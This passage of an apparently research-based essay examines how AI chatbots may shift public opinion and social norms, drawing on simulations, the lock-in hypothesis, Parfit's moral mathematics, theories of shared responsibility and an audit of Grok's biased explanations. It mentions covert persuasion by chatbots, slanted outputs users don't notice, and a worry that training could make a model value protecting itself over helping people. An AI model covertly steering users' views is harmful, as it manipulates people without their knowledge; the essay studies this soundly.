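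How people respond to disagreement also affects how far the average view moves. In a variant of the simulation, users held their starting view less firmly the more their neighbors disagreed with it, and the average moved less toward the AI's lean, whereas in the main simulation, users who held their starting views less firmly moved further. When strongly opinionated users in the variant became less likely to use AI, the average moved further toward the AI's lean, although one might expect the reverse. The researchers don't explain these patterns, and nobody has measured which version better describes real users.

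The straight-line version also assumes that editing pulls all opinions toward one point, but the evidence for this is mixed. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unconfident and by only 2.6 for those who had seemed confident, which fits the assumption. But the same help made political positions look more extreme, which a formula that pulls everyone inward cannot produce. An explicit instruction to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce the effect.

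Nobody has checked the multiplier against real changes in opinion. The eight-week field experiment with covert persuasion surveyed users but not the people they talked to, so it cannot confirm or rule out amplification. Researchers could test for amplification by giving an editing tool to some whole communities but not others, then surveying everyone, including people who never used the tool.

### When models learn from changed users

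The network model treats the AI as fixed, but developers train later models partly on text and feedback from people whom earlier models have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will reinforce the views people already hold and crowd out alternatives until the dominant beliefs are very hard to change.

In one mathematical model, *n* people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, which each person repeatedly measures with some error. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's stated confidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, this double counting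 makes the group's confidence grow exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. Early errors then become permanent, and the group never settles on the right answer. If the product is 1 or less, the group does eventually settle on the right answer.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Much smaller weights would be enough for a chatbot with a billion users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the AI averages its users, *a* is 1/*n* and the product is *b*. Lock-in then requires people to give the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence warrants. The result therefore depends on how developers combine what users tell a model, as well as on the number of users. It also assumes that a right answer exists. Some norms, such as which side of the road to drive on, have no right answer,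 though a society can still get stuck with a convention that no longer suits it.

The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with different views on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all their views and announced a summary. The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, and then revised their views. By the end of each simulation, the views had gathered near one extreme. But copies of one model may agree more readily than people do, and the simulated people received no new evidence.

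Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend also bent downward on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from earlier users. Among the most active 1 percent of users, six measures of variety all pointed to a decline after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

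The researchers call this evidence preliminary because other things may have changed on the same dates. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. The messages also show only what people wrote about, which is weak evidence of what they believed. Someone who asks about only one religion this month may still be interested in the others.

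How quickly a model absorbs its users' changed views may also matter. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modeled a population in which everyone starts with an independent estimate of a fact and then repeatedly averages their neighbors' beliefs with an AI's summary of the population's beliefs. If the AI updates slowly enough, its developers can weight the training data so that people end up closer to the truth across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, no range of weightings reliably helps, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs it has just shaped. Separate AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every environment the researchers considered.

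### A moved average and reduced variety

In the model Acemoglu and colleagues use, everyone eventually agrees with or without an AI, and the AI changes only what they agree on. A loss of variety and a change in the average view can each happen without the other.

Suppose four people's opinions are scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Adding 0.1 to each raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing the differences between them. Moving each original score halfway to 0.5 halves the differences without changing the average. Moving each halfway to 0.7 raises the average to 0.6 and also halves the differences. A researcher would therefore need to measure both the average and the variety of opinions to detect all these changes.

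In the network model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, AI edits bring posts closer together, but people's private opinions need not become more alike as a result. If everyone pays equal attention to everyone, they all receive the same social influence, and only their starting views keep them apart. When those starting views have a weight (λ) of 0.3, two people who started 0.5 apart end up 0.15 apart with or without AI, but their edited posts are only 0.12 apart. Public writing can therefore lose variety that people's opinions still have, and studies of published text would then overstate how much people have come to think alike.

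*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) shows that retraining can also shift a population's writing style without making it more uniform than a fixed model would. Suppose every writer settles halfway between a personal style and the model's. The difference between any two writers halves, whether or not developers retrain the model on what they write. Writers gather around a fixed model's original style, but if the model is retrained, its original lean eventually disappears and they gather around an average of their own preferred styles, weighted by how much of each person's text goes into training.

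This is nearly the opposite of lock-in, because these writers never give up their preferred styles. If repeated exposure changed their preferences too, the original lean might survive. Developers may also restore that lean whenever they adjust a new version to their own policies.

Personalization preserves more variety in this model. If each writer had a separate assistant that drew two thirds of its feedback from that writer and one third from everyone, the differences between writers would shrink by a quarter instead of a half. But personalized assistants can still share a bias. In the experiment with a chatbot as a "thinking partner", people's advice did not become more alike, but their priorities shifted in the same direction.

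Studies of AI-assisted writing often find both a shift in the average and a narrower spread. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made writers seem more confident on average and reduced the standard deviation of their apparent confidence from 24.1 to 20.5. Readers' impressions of writers became more uniform on 22 of 29 measures.

How people use a model matters too. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were more alike and 69 percent more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without access. People who used the model little or only for advice wrote essays as varied as the unaided ones. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The study that found AI makes writers look more extreme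 always gave its models the writer's own position, whereas heavy users here often left the writing to the model, which may explain the different results.

An institution's average judgment can shift even if none of its members change their minds. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers at a large machine learning conference in 2026. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. A detection program classified 21 percent of the conference's reviews as AI-generated. If the one-point difference held for all of those reviews, they would have raised the conference's average score by about 0.2 points without any human reviewer becoming more generous. Authors who learned from these reviews what the field rewards might then put less work into writing clearly.

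People may also give up more variety than they would like. A writer who adopts the model's style becomes easier to read but makes it harder for other writers to stand out, and has little reason to consider that effect on them. Thejaswi and colleagues analyze a case in which all writers have the same preferences and their distinctive habits don't overlap. If each values being easy to read more than being distinctive, but no more than twice as much, everyone moves toward the model's style, although all would be better off if nobody did.

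## Parfit on wrongs made of imperceptible effects

Each writer who adopts a model's style can say that her choice makes no noticeable difference to the variety of public writing. If millions of others can truthfully say the same, it is hard to explain why any of them should choose differently. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) traces this kind of excuse to five mistakes in "moral mathematics", the calculation of how much good or harm an act does.

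### Five mistakes

On the share-of-the-total view, each member of a group counts as having produced an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose flood water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Four people besides you are available. If you join them, your share is a fifth of the hundred lives, or 20, whereas you could save ten other people by yourself elsewhere. The view therefore favors joining, but the four would have saved the miners without you, so the ten other people die needlessly. In another version, the rescue needs you and three others, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share is now 25, so the view favors leaving, but then a hundred people die so that fifty can be saved. Parfit instead compares everything that would happen if you acted with everything that would happen if you didn't.

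The second mistake is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so by Parfit's own test neither of them harmed him. Parfit concludes that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid blaming bystanders, he defines the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. This excludes Fred Astaire, even though the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

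Some philosophers doubt that Parfit can correct both mistakes at once. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, discusses Ben Eggleston's objection that Parfit rejects counting each person's share of the total but then counts mere membership of a group. Petersson replies that membership need not count. X's shot was a cause of the death, even though it made no difference to whether the man died, and that causal role could be what makes the shot wrong.

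The third mistake is to ignore small chances. Parfit cites an estimate that one voter in a large, closely divided state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate would bring 200 million Americans an average benefit of *b*, the expected benefit of voting is 200 million × *b*/100 million, or 2*b*. Someone who cares about everyone equally should vote if the burden of voting is less than 2*b*. Similarly, nuclear engineers can't dismiss a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail disastrously, because there are many components and many days.

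The fourth mistake is to ignore small effects on large numbers of people. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody minds two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour. If most people drive, everyone loses a lot of time every day.

The fifth mistake is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. In Parfit's example, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, suffering from thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to put in a cart that will go to the men. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Once there are a hundred pints in the cart, no man could feel the difference that one more makes. If imperceptible effects don't count, the other nine hundred people have no reason to contribute, although their water would greatly relieve the men's thirst.

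Parfit distinguishes imperceptible effects from perceptible harms whose cause goes unnoticed. A dose of radiation that nobody feels can cause cancer years later, and nobody disputes that this is harmful. The dispute is about effects that are themselves too small to notice.

### The torturers

In Parfit's first torture case, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. The victims start the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no victim can feel any single turn, all of them end up in severe pain. A torturer can't excuse himself on the grounds that no single turn hurt, because he caused his victim severe pain by turning the switch a thousand times.

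The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as he did under the old method.

Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each may inflict a tiny amount of pain on each of a thousand people, which adds up to as much as he once inflicted on one person. This explanation requires that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Or each may act wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts severe pain. This second explanation could hold even if pain can't get worse unnoticed.

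In a third case, only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. Knowing this, he presses his button, which has the same effect as the 501st turn on an ordinary day. Since he belongs to no group, his act could be wrong only on the first explanation. In 1984 Parfit was "inclined to believe" that this Single Torturer acts wrongly. But he knew many people who disagreed, so he recommended the group explanation as less controversial.

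Parfit uses the desert case again to argue that pain can change imperceptibly. Suppose a man's thirst can't become less painful unless he notices. He wouldn't notice the effect of one more pint in the cart, so his thirst is at least as painful with 101 pints as with 100, at least as painful with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. If "at least as painful as" carries over from one step to the next, a full pint relieves his thirst no better than a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so Parfit rejects the assumption that the man must notice. He thinks a pain is worse if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop, and that people can be slightly mistaken about either.

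The total amount of pain may not be all that matters, though. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) imagines a thousand Inflictors who each give a barely perceptible shock to a different thousand people, so that a million people feel a very slight pain for eight hours. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer whose shocks are equally strong, but what she does seems less wrong. McMahan argues that this is because only the Harmless Torturer adds to someone's agony.

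### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit soon became less willing to rely on the group explanation. In the 1987 reprint of his book, as McMahan points out, he stated outright that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, and asked how it could matter whether someone adds to harm done by other people or by nature. In *What We Together Do*, a rough, unfinished draft dated March 29, 1988, Parfit (1988) withdraws the claim that we sometimes need to appeal to the effects of what a group does, and writes that "the mistake was mine".

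The draft deals with the two shooters by distinguishing what would be right given all the facts from what is right given what a person has reason to believe. If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing someone, which is enough to make his act wrong. If they had agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because that made the other likely to shoot. In the hardest version, they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, and Parfit says only that they may deserve blame for their motives.

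Parfit also replaces the Single Torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who gets a turn on the machine. The uncle tells him that a flash of lightning has half primed the machines. If the uncle is lying and other torturers primed them, the nephew is part of a group, but the victims feel the same pain either way. Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button is also the same in both cases.

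The group explanation also turned out to depend on its rival, because working out who belongs to the group that harms the victims requires identifying the people whose acts have some real effect, however small.

Parfit still thought people could benefit from considering what they do together, as a "Moral Microscope" for effects too small to arouse sympathy. But he preferred another aid, Glover Pairs, named after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair the filter on his exhaust slightly worsens the air for a huge number of people. Parfit suggested that this driver imagine a city in which each such driver imposes the same total amount of pollution on one person. He argued that the two cases are morally equivalent if the suffering is distributed in the same way.

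The draft leaves aside whether pain can become imperceptibly worse. But without the group explanation, the case against the Harmless Torturers depends on the claim that it can, unless some of their acts have perceptible effects.

### Kagan's thousand switches

In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore acts with imperceptible effects, but objects that he treats pain as the model for all harm. In real cases, people can suffer damage to their interests without knowing it, or absorb a painless dose of a dangerous chemical. She would instead ask whether an act increases the risk of harm, a test that doesn't require anyone to have a pain they can't feel.

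Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also finds imperceptible pain hard to believe in, since pain is bad because of how it feels. He thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, don't need to appeal to it. In his example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance that her purchase triggers another order. If it does, 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for every one he sold.

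Kagan argues that torture must work in a similar way. Suppose someone is connected to a machine with a thousand switches. He says he isn't in pain when all the switches are off, and says he is when they are all on. If every state felt the same as the one before it, his answer could never change. So at least one switch must change how he feels, even if he can detect the change only by comparing the states before and after it with a third. Nobody knows which switches do this, so everyone who flips one risks making his pain worse.

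This argument assumes that a change in the man's answers reflects a change in what he feels. Kagan assumes this because he takes the answers to be immediate reports of the man's experience. But Kagan also suggests that the man might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. Someone repeatedly answering a borderline question might vary that much without feeling any different.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that in some cases an act has no chance of making a difference. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist view against her, arguing that such cases are always misdescribed because either many acts each make a tiny difference or a few acts trigger large ones. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* explores a third possibility, that there may be no fact of the matter about whether one more act contributes to the harm.

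Nefsky adds that even if an act could make a difference, the chance may be too small to matter in practice. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, likewise disputes Kagan's and Parfit's use of expected consequences. Kagan's figure of 1 in 25 holds only if the customer has no idea how many chickens the butcher will sell. Kagan accepts that if she knew her purchase would be the 67th and last of the day, its expected harm would be zero.

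### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky herself argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many people vote because they think their vote helps elect their candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the result. She doesn't count superfluous causal contributions as help. On her account, a contribution can help as long as the outcome might still fail to occur partly for lack of such contributions. A pint of water can therefore help if the men might still go thirsty partly because too few people give, but not if the cart is already full.

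A skeptic could reply that someone who cares only about the men's thirst has no reason to help in this sense if the men will suffer just as much without her pint. But Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that appeals to group membership have a worse problem. If "doing my part" means doing something useful, we first need to know why one pint is useful. If it means showing solidarity, she could do that just as well by holding up a banner as by giving water.

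She also thinks that the resulting obligation is "imperfect", a term from Kant. People who want to limit climate change don't have to refuse every flight or car trip, but they have to refuse enough of them. Whether they have met their obligation depends on their choices over time, so it is usually a mistake to ask whether a particular drive was wrong.

### Users, developers and the five mistakes

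Someone who posts a paragraph edited by a chatbot may shift each reader's opinion very slightly. Many other users' posts have similar effects, so her position is like that of a Harmless Torturer or of someone with a pint of water. But Parfit's principle for such cases applies only to people who know the combined effect of enough acts like theirs and believe that enough others will act the same way. The torturers meet both conditions, but a chatbot user usually can't tell that the model leans one way.

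A developer's policy affects many people, each of them slightly but repeatedly. It is as if one torturer controlled all thousand machines and pressed the button a thousand times. The developer's own choice produces the whole effect, so there is no need to ask what a group does. A developer can also test whether its own model leans a particular way, even if it can't yet measure the effect on a society's norms.

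Both could make all five mistakes.

| Mistake | How a user could make it | How a developer could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | Dividing the change in a norm by the number of users | Dividing it by market share |
| Ignoring sets of acts | Reasoning that other people will spread the phrase anyway | Reasoning that rival models have the same lean |
| Ignoring small chances | Assuming that her post can't be the one that tips a norm | Dismissing a small risk that a norm changes for good |
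| Ignoring small effects | Sending a slightly slanted draft because it barely sways each reader | Dismissing a tiny average shift across all users |
| Ignoring imperceptible effects | Assuming that what readers can't notice can't matter | Assuming the same about what users can't notice in themselves |

A company with a third of the market might claim responsibility for a third of a norm shift. Under Parfit's test, the company's effect is the difference between the actual norm and what the norm would have been if the company had chosen differently. That difference could be less than a third of the shift if rival models lean the same way, or more if users pass the change on to other people, as in the network model of Tsirtsis and colleagues.

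Companies with similar leans are also in much the same position as the two shooters. Each can say that its users would have met the same lean elsewhere. In 1984 Parfit could have answered that the companies together change the norm, whatever their separate shares of the responsibility. On his 1988 view, what a company should do depends on what it has reason to expect. If there is some chance that enough of its rivals will correct their leans, and it would lose nothing by correcting its own, it should correct it, because doing so can't make the outcome worse and might make it better. If it would lose something by correcting its lean and its rivals certainly won't follow, the argument fails.

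Small chances matter because norms can have thresholds, as Joel Feinberg's accumulative harms do. A norm of making polite excuses may survive only while enough people expect them, so one more candid refusal could, in principle, end it. The chance that one user's message has this effect is minute. A developer is more like Parfit's nuclear engineers, since it makes many decisions about tone and emphasis, and each could change a norm among hundreds of millions of people.

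A Glover Pair can show how much a small effect adds up to across many people. If 100 million people each shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, the average effect of the covert argument for or against universal basic income, the total would be the same as if 3.4 million people had each shifted by a full standard deviation, which few would call trivial. But the comparison assumes that a shift ten times as large matters ten times as much, which is doubtful for opinions because a large shift may reverse someone's view while a small one only makes her a little less sure.

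Some of a model's influence doesn't involve the fifth mistake, because people can notice the result. In the wedding invitation example, guests and hosts could easily notice that a vague excuse now gives offense, but they would not notice the cause, as with the dose of radiation.

McMahan's Inflictors case raises the question of whether small effects build up in the same people. If each conversation's effect fades before the next one, a chatbot's users resemble the million people who each feel one slight pain. Unlike pain, however, a changed expectation can spread from one person to others. A norm could therefore change through slight shifts in many people, even if those shifts never add up to a large one in any individual.

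### Where an opinion differs from a pain

Everyone agrees that the torturers' victims are in a terrible state, so we only have to explain who acts wrongly. But when a norm changes, people may disagree about whether anything bad has happened. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, describes harm from online speech as contested. For example, some people see "safe spaces" as protection from psychological harm, while others think they harm people's access to knowledge.

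The same reasoning applies to benefits. If greater candor would improve a society, a developer whose model encourages it is like someone adding a pint of water to the cart in Parfit's example, and his principles give the developer a reason to continue. The principles imply that tiny shifts can matter morally, but someone has to judge the resulting norm on other grounds before using them to condemn or recommend anything.

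Users may also welcome the change. Parfit measures how bad a pain is by how much the sufferer minds it, but a woman who has come to find polite excuses shabby probably doesn't mind having changed her view, and may think she has learned something. Her approval can't settle whether the change was good, because she is judging it by a standard the model helped give her. Shrader-Frechette's point about unnoticed damage to interests is more useful here than Parfit's account of pain. *SHAPE* gives the possible example of epistemic injustice (wronging people as sources of knowledge), which could get worse if many people use systems that consistently favor certain perspectives.

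An electric current also hurts its victim whatever he thinks of it, whereas a person can judge a model's output before accepting it. If a user considers an argument and accepts it, her new opinion is partly her own doing. This defense is weaker when she doesn't notice the model's bias, and most people who wrote with biased autocomplete didn't notice it. Her judgment also covers only her own opinion or draft. She may accept a draft that candidly declines an invitation to her cousin's wedding because it suits that occasion, without considering whether everyone should stop making polite excuses.

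People can also react against an influence once they notice it. Repeated exposure to a model's habits doesn't always push people in the same direction, as the rise and fall of "delve" suggests, whereas each turn of the torturers' switch adds to the current. So a developer can't calculate the total effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

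## Who is responsible when one policy runs through millions of conversations

Suppose the change in the wedding invitation example was for the worse, and people lost a kind excuse they had good reason to keep. Users sent the candid refusals. Employees wrote the guideline that made the drafts candid, their company released the model, and rival companies released models with the same tendency. Asking who is responsible could mean asking who deserves blame or who now has to do something about it. Philosophers who write about joint outcomes disagree partly because they are not all answering the same question.

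### Four accounts of joint responsibility

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on taking part. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many planes flew that hardly any airman made a difference to the firestorm. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

An engineer who helps train a model also intends to contribute to a joint project, so on this view she can't excuse herself by saying that her colleagues would have finished it without her. The account doesn't fit users well, because a woman who asks a chatbot to help her decline an invitation isn't trying to do anything together with its other users, and she may not know that their drafts resemble hers. Kutz treats pollution by millions of drivers as a harder case than a bombing raid for much the same reason.

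In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a government policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He held an official responsible to the extent that her acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming everyone, which leaves nobody in particular to answer for the outcome. In 2014 he added that organizations should make specific people responsible in advance for how decisions get made.

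Responsibility within AI companies is also spread across many people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. The company concedes that nobody can keep all the behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head. Anthropic gives more credit to individuals. The preface to its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, names Amanda Askell as the primary author and describes what several others wrote. This helps identify who chose a value, but not who should have noticed its effect on users. Thompson's later proposal would fill this gap if a company assigned someone to look for leans before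 each release.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can itself be responsible, partly because a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. For example, three reviewers might think their company should correct a lean in its model only if the lean is real, reaches many users and can be corrected without damaging the model.

| | Is it real? | Does it reach many users? | Is it safe to correct? | Should we correct it? |
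|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three reviewers vote only on whether to correct the lean, the company leaves it alone, even though a majority accepts each reason for correcting it. If the company instead follows the majority on each reason, it corrects the lean against the advice of all three reviewers. To be consistent, the company needs a way of forming judgments that doesn't just copy the reviewers' conclusions.

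List and Pettit hold that such a group is responsible for a choice if something morally important is at stake, the group can understand the choice and get the relevant evidence, and it controls which option it takes. They cite the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts convicted nobody. If only individuals can be responsible, a badly organized company can do great harm for which no one is fully responsible. Holding the company responsible doesn't excuse its staff, who may also have acted wrongly.

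Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) deals with injustice that has no culprit. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer is converting the building. The apartments near her job cost too much. She finds one she could afford farther away, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she doesn't have. Everyone she deals with obeys the law and most treat her decently, yet she and her children may end up homeless. Young thinks people who contribute to such outcomes by following accepted rules share a responsibility to change them by acting together, even though they deserve no blame. How much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organize with others.

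Young's account applies best to users. Someone who sends a candid draft has done nothing blameworthy, but she could still support efforts to find out how chatbots are changing manners. Young did not intend her account to replace blame where an identifiable person or organization has done wrong, so it would be a mistake to call a norm shift structural if one company's decision largely explains it.

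### One decision and all its outputs

A user can truthfully say that her message barely affected the norm, since only a few messages would change if she stopped sending candid refusals. Parfit's example of the harmless torturers suggests that this is not always a good excuse. The developer of a popular model can't truthfully say the same about a guideline that governs every draft, because dropping it would change them all.

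A developer sets one policy for millions of conversations and doesn't decide on each output separately, so it can't defend the policy by saying that each output is harmless. In the same way, a city that sets all its traffic lights badly can't defend the timing by pointing out that each driver loses only two seconds at each light.

A developer can still argue that the total effect is negligible, perhaps because its guideline hardly alters the drafts, users rewrite them, or other influences cancel out their effect. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion shows that a hidden instruction can have very little effect on a chatbot's users. But the developer needs evidence about the total effect to support this argument, and the small size of each contribution doesn't provide it.

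### The guideline behind Grok's explanations

The social network X has a button, "Explain this post", that makes xAI's model Grok add context to someone else's post. X published Grok's instructions for this task, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could test them. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts on abortion, each from a different account, and ran Grok on each post five times with X's instructions. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, or 1,170 in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

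For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4 percent opposed it.

X's instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. One guideline calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unashamed of unfashionable opinions). Including it sharply increased pro-life claims and reduced pro-choice and neutral ones. The table shows the researchers' estimates in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

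| Bias toward the pro-life side | With all four guidelines | Increase caused by this guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting pro-life posts more than pro-choice ones | 24 (9 to 38) | 20 (11 to 28) |
| Opposing pro-choice posts more than pro-life ones | 4 (1 to 8) | 5 (2 to 8) |

Without this guideline, neither bias was distinguishable from zero. No other guideline reliably increased both biases, although asking for context and backstory made the claims more neutral and asking for scientific studies made them less neutral.

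The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and the researchers reached Grok through xAI's API rather than the button. They didn't show the explanations to any readers, so the audit can't establish that anyone's view of abortion changed. But it does show how much control a single instruction can give. X could have removed most of the bias by deleting one guideline, whereas a person who pressed the button could at most have ignored the answer.

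The test also took only 1,950 requests (five versions of the instructions, 78 posts and five repetitions), so a company could easily run one like it before launching such a feature. But someone would have had to think of testing posts about abortion, since X uses the same guidelines for every subject.

### Intention, control and foresight

X may not have intended Grok to favor either side on abortion. Developers often don't intend their models' leanings, and training can have effects well beyond its target. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. They worry that Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act that way in other situations.

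Lack of intent reduces blame, but it doesn't remove the duty to correct the problem. A grocer who unknowingly sells contaminated food is less guilty than a poisoner, but once she finds out, she has to take it off the shelves. After an audit like the one of Grok, keeping the guideline is also a choice. OpenAI accepts a version of this point, since it treats behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec as a "serious bug" even when training produced it by accident. However, it may fix such a bug by changing either the behavior or the Spec, and a lean that doesn't conflict with the Spec wouldn't count as a bug.

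A lean that comes from the training text is harder to trace to a single decision. Thousands of small choices about websites, raters and filters may have contributed, and perhaps nobody considered their combined effect. The company still decides whether to release the model, but no company can examine all of a model's many traits. Its responsibility for an accidental lean should therefore depend on how easily reasonable testing would have found it, and on how long the company keeps the model in use afterwards.

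Other people also steer a model's outputs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other system rules, the instructions of businesses that build on the model, users' requests, and finally guidelines that a user can override without mentioning them. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly permits swearing. If a campaign tells a model to write one-sided leaflets, the campaign bears most of the responsibility for their slant.

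People can override a default only if they know about it. A user who doesn't know that the model's drafts favor candor over tact has no reason to ask for more tact. OpenAI gives businesses broad freedom partly because it trusts that those that restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may discourage restrictions that annoy users, but customers can't leave because of a slant they haven't noticed.

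Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes that duties should follow control, and that companies sharing control should share the duties. In the audit, most of the measured bias came from X's instructions rather than from xAI's training of Grok. The company that deploys a model can therefore have a larger effect on its bias than the team that trained it.

A developer often can't foresee what a policy will do to a society, and it might also offer this as an excuse. Nobody predicted that "delve" would spread into podcasts and then become embarrassing to use. But a developer can predict that any model will lean in some ways, and it can test for those leans. On Thompson's account, ignorance can excuse an official, but it is a poor excuse for someone who could easily have found out.

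Responsibility is hardest to assign when models from different companies lean the same way. Kutz's account doesn't apply to the companies as a group, because competitors that happen to train on similar text have no joint plan. List and Pettit's doesn't either, because an industry that can't form judgments or make decisions is not an agent. Young's account does apply, and under it the companies with the largest audiences would bear the most responsibility. They could agree on a common set of test questions and publish how their models answer. Each company is still responsible for what its own policies add to the shared lean, such as the effect of X's guideline on Grok's explanations.

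### A duty to look

If ignorance excuses only those who couldn't have known, it matters whether a developer has to try to find out. Lange argues that the developer does have to try, because its relationship with a regular user is fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgment over another person's important interests and has to put those interests first.

The argument begins with the developer's control over how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users can't inspect the training data or the company's tests, so they can't properly protect themselves. They also come to rely on the assistant as they tell it more about themselves. Control and dependence aren't enough to make a relationship fiduciary, since employers have a lot of control over employees but aren't their fiduciaries. For Lange, the decisive step is the developer's undertaking to the user. The developer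 makes it by designing an assistant that appears attentive and acts as if it were on the user's side, which invites the user's trust and creates duties that the developer's terms of service can't cancel.

Developers have a duty of care, which includes a duty to learn what they need to know to make good decisions. Lange gives the examples of users whose delusions grow over weeks as a chatbot agrees with them, and users who gradually replace their friends with a chatbot. Users who read one reply at a time are unlikely to notice these changes, but the developer could see them in data from many conversations. A developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look has therefore failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

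Lange limits the duty to reasonable efforts, but would not let the developer alone decide what is reasonable. If the developer says monitoring would be too expensive, independent reviewers should be able to examine its systems and cost estimates and publish their findings. The developer also could not avoid the duty by designing a product that hides harmful patterns from it and using privacy as a pretext, though protecting privacy for its own sake does limit what the duty requires.

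Lange notes that the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object to broader proposals to treat platforms as fiduciaries, because the label could displace stronger measures against them. A skeptic could also deny that a chatbot company is a fiduciary on the grounds that a polite tone does not amount to an undertaking, at least when someone mainly uses the assistant to fix spreadsheets. Lange thinks months of use, personal settings and accumulated private information are enough even for a general-purpose assistant.

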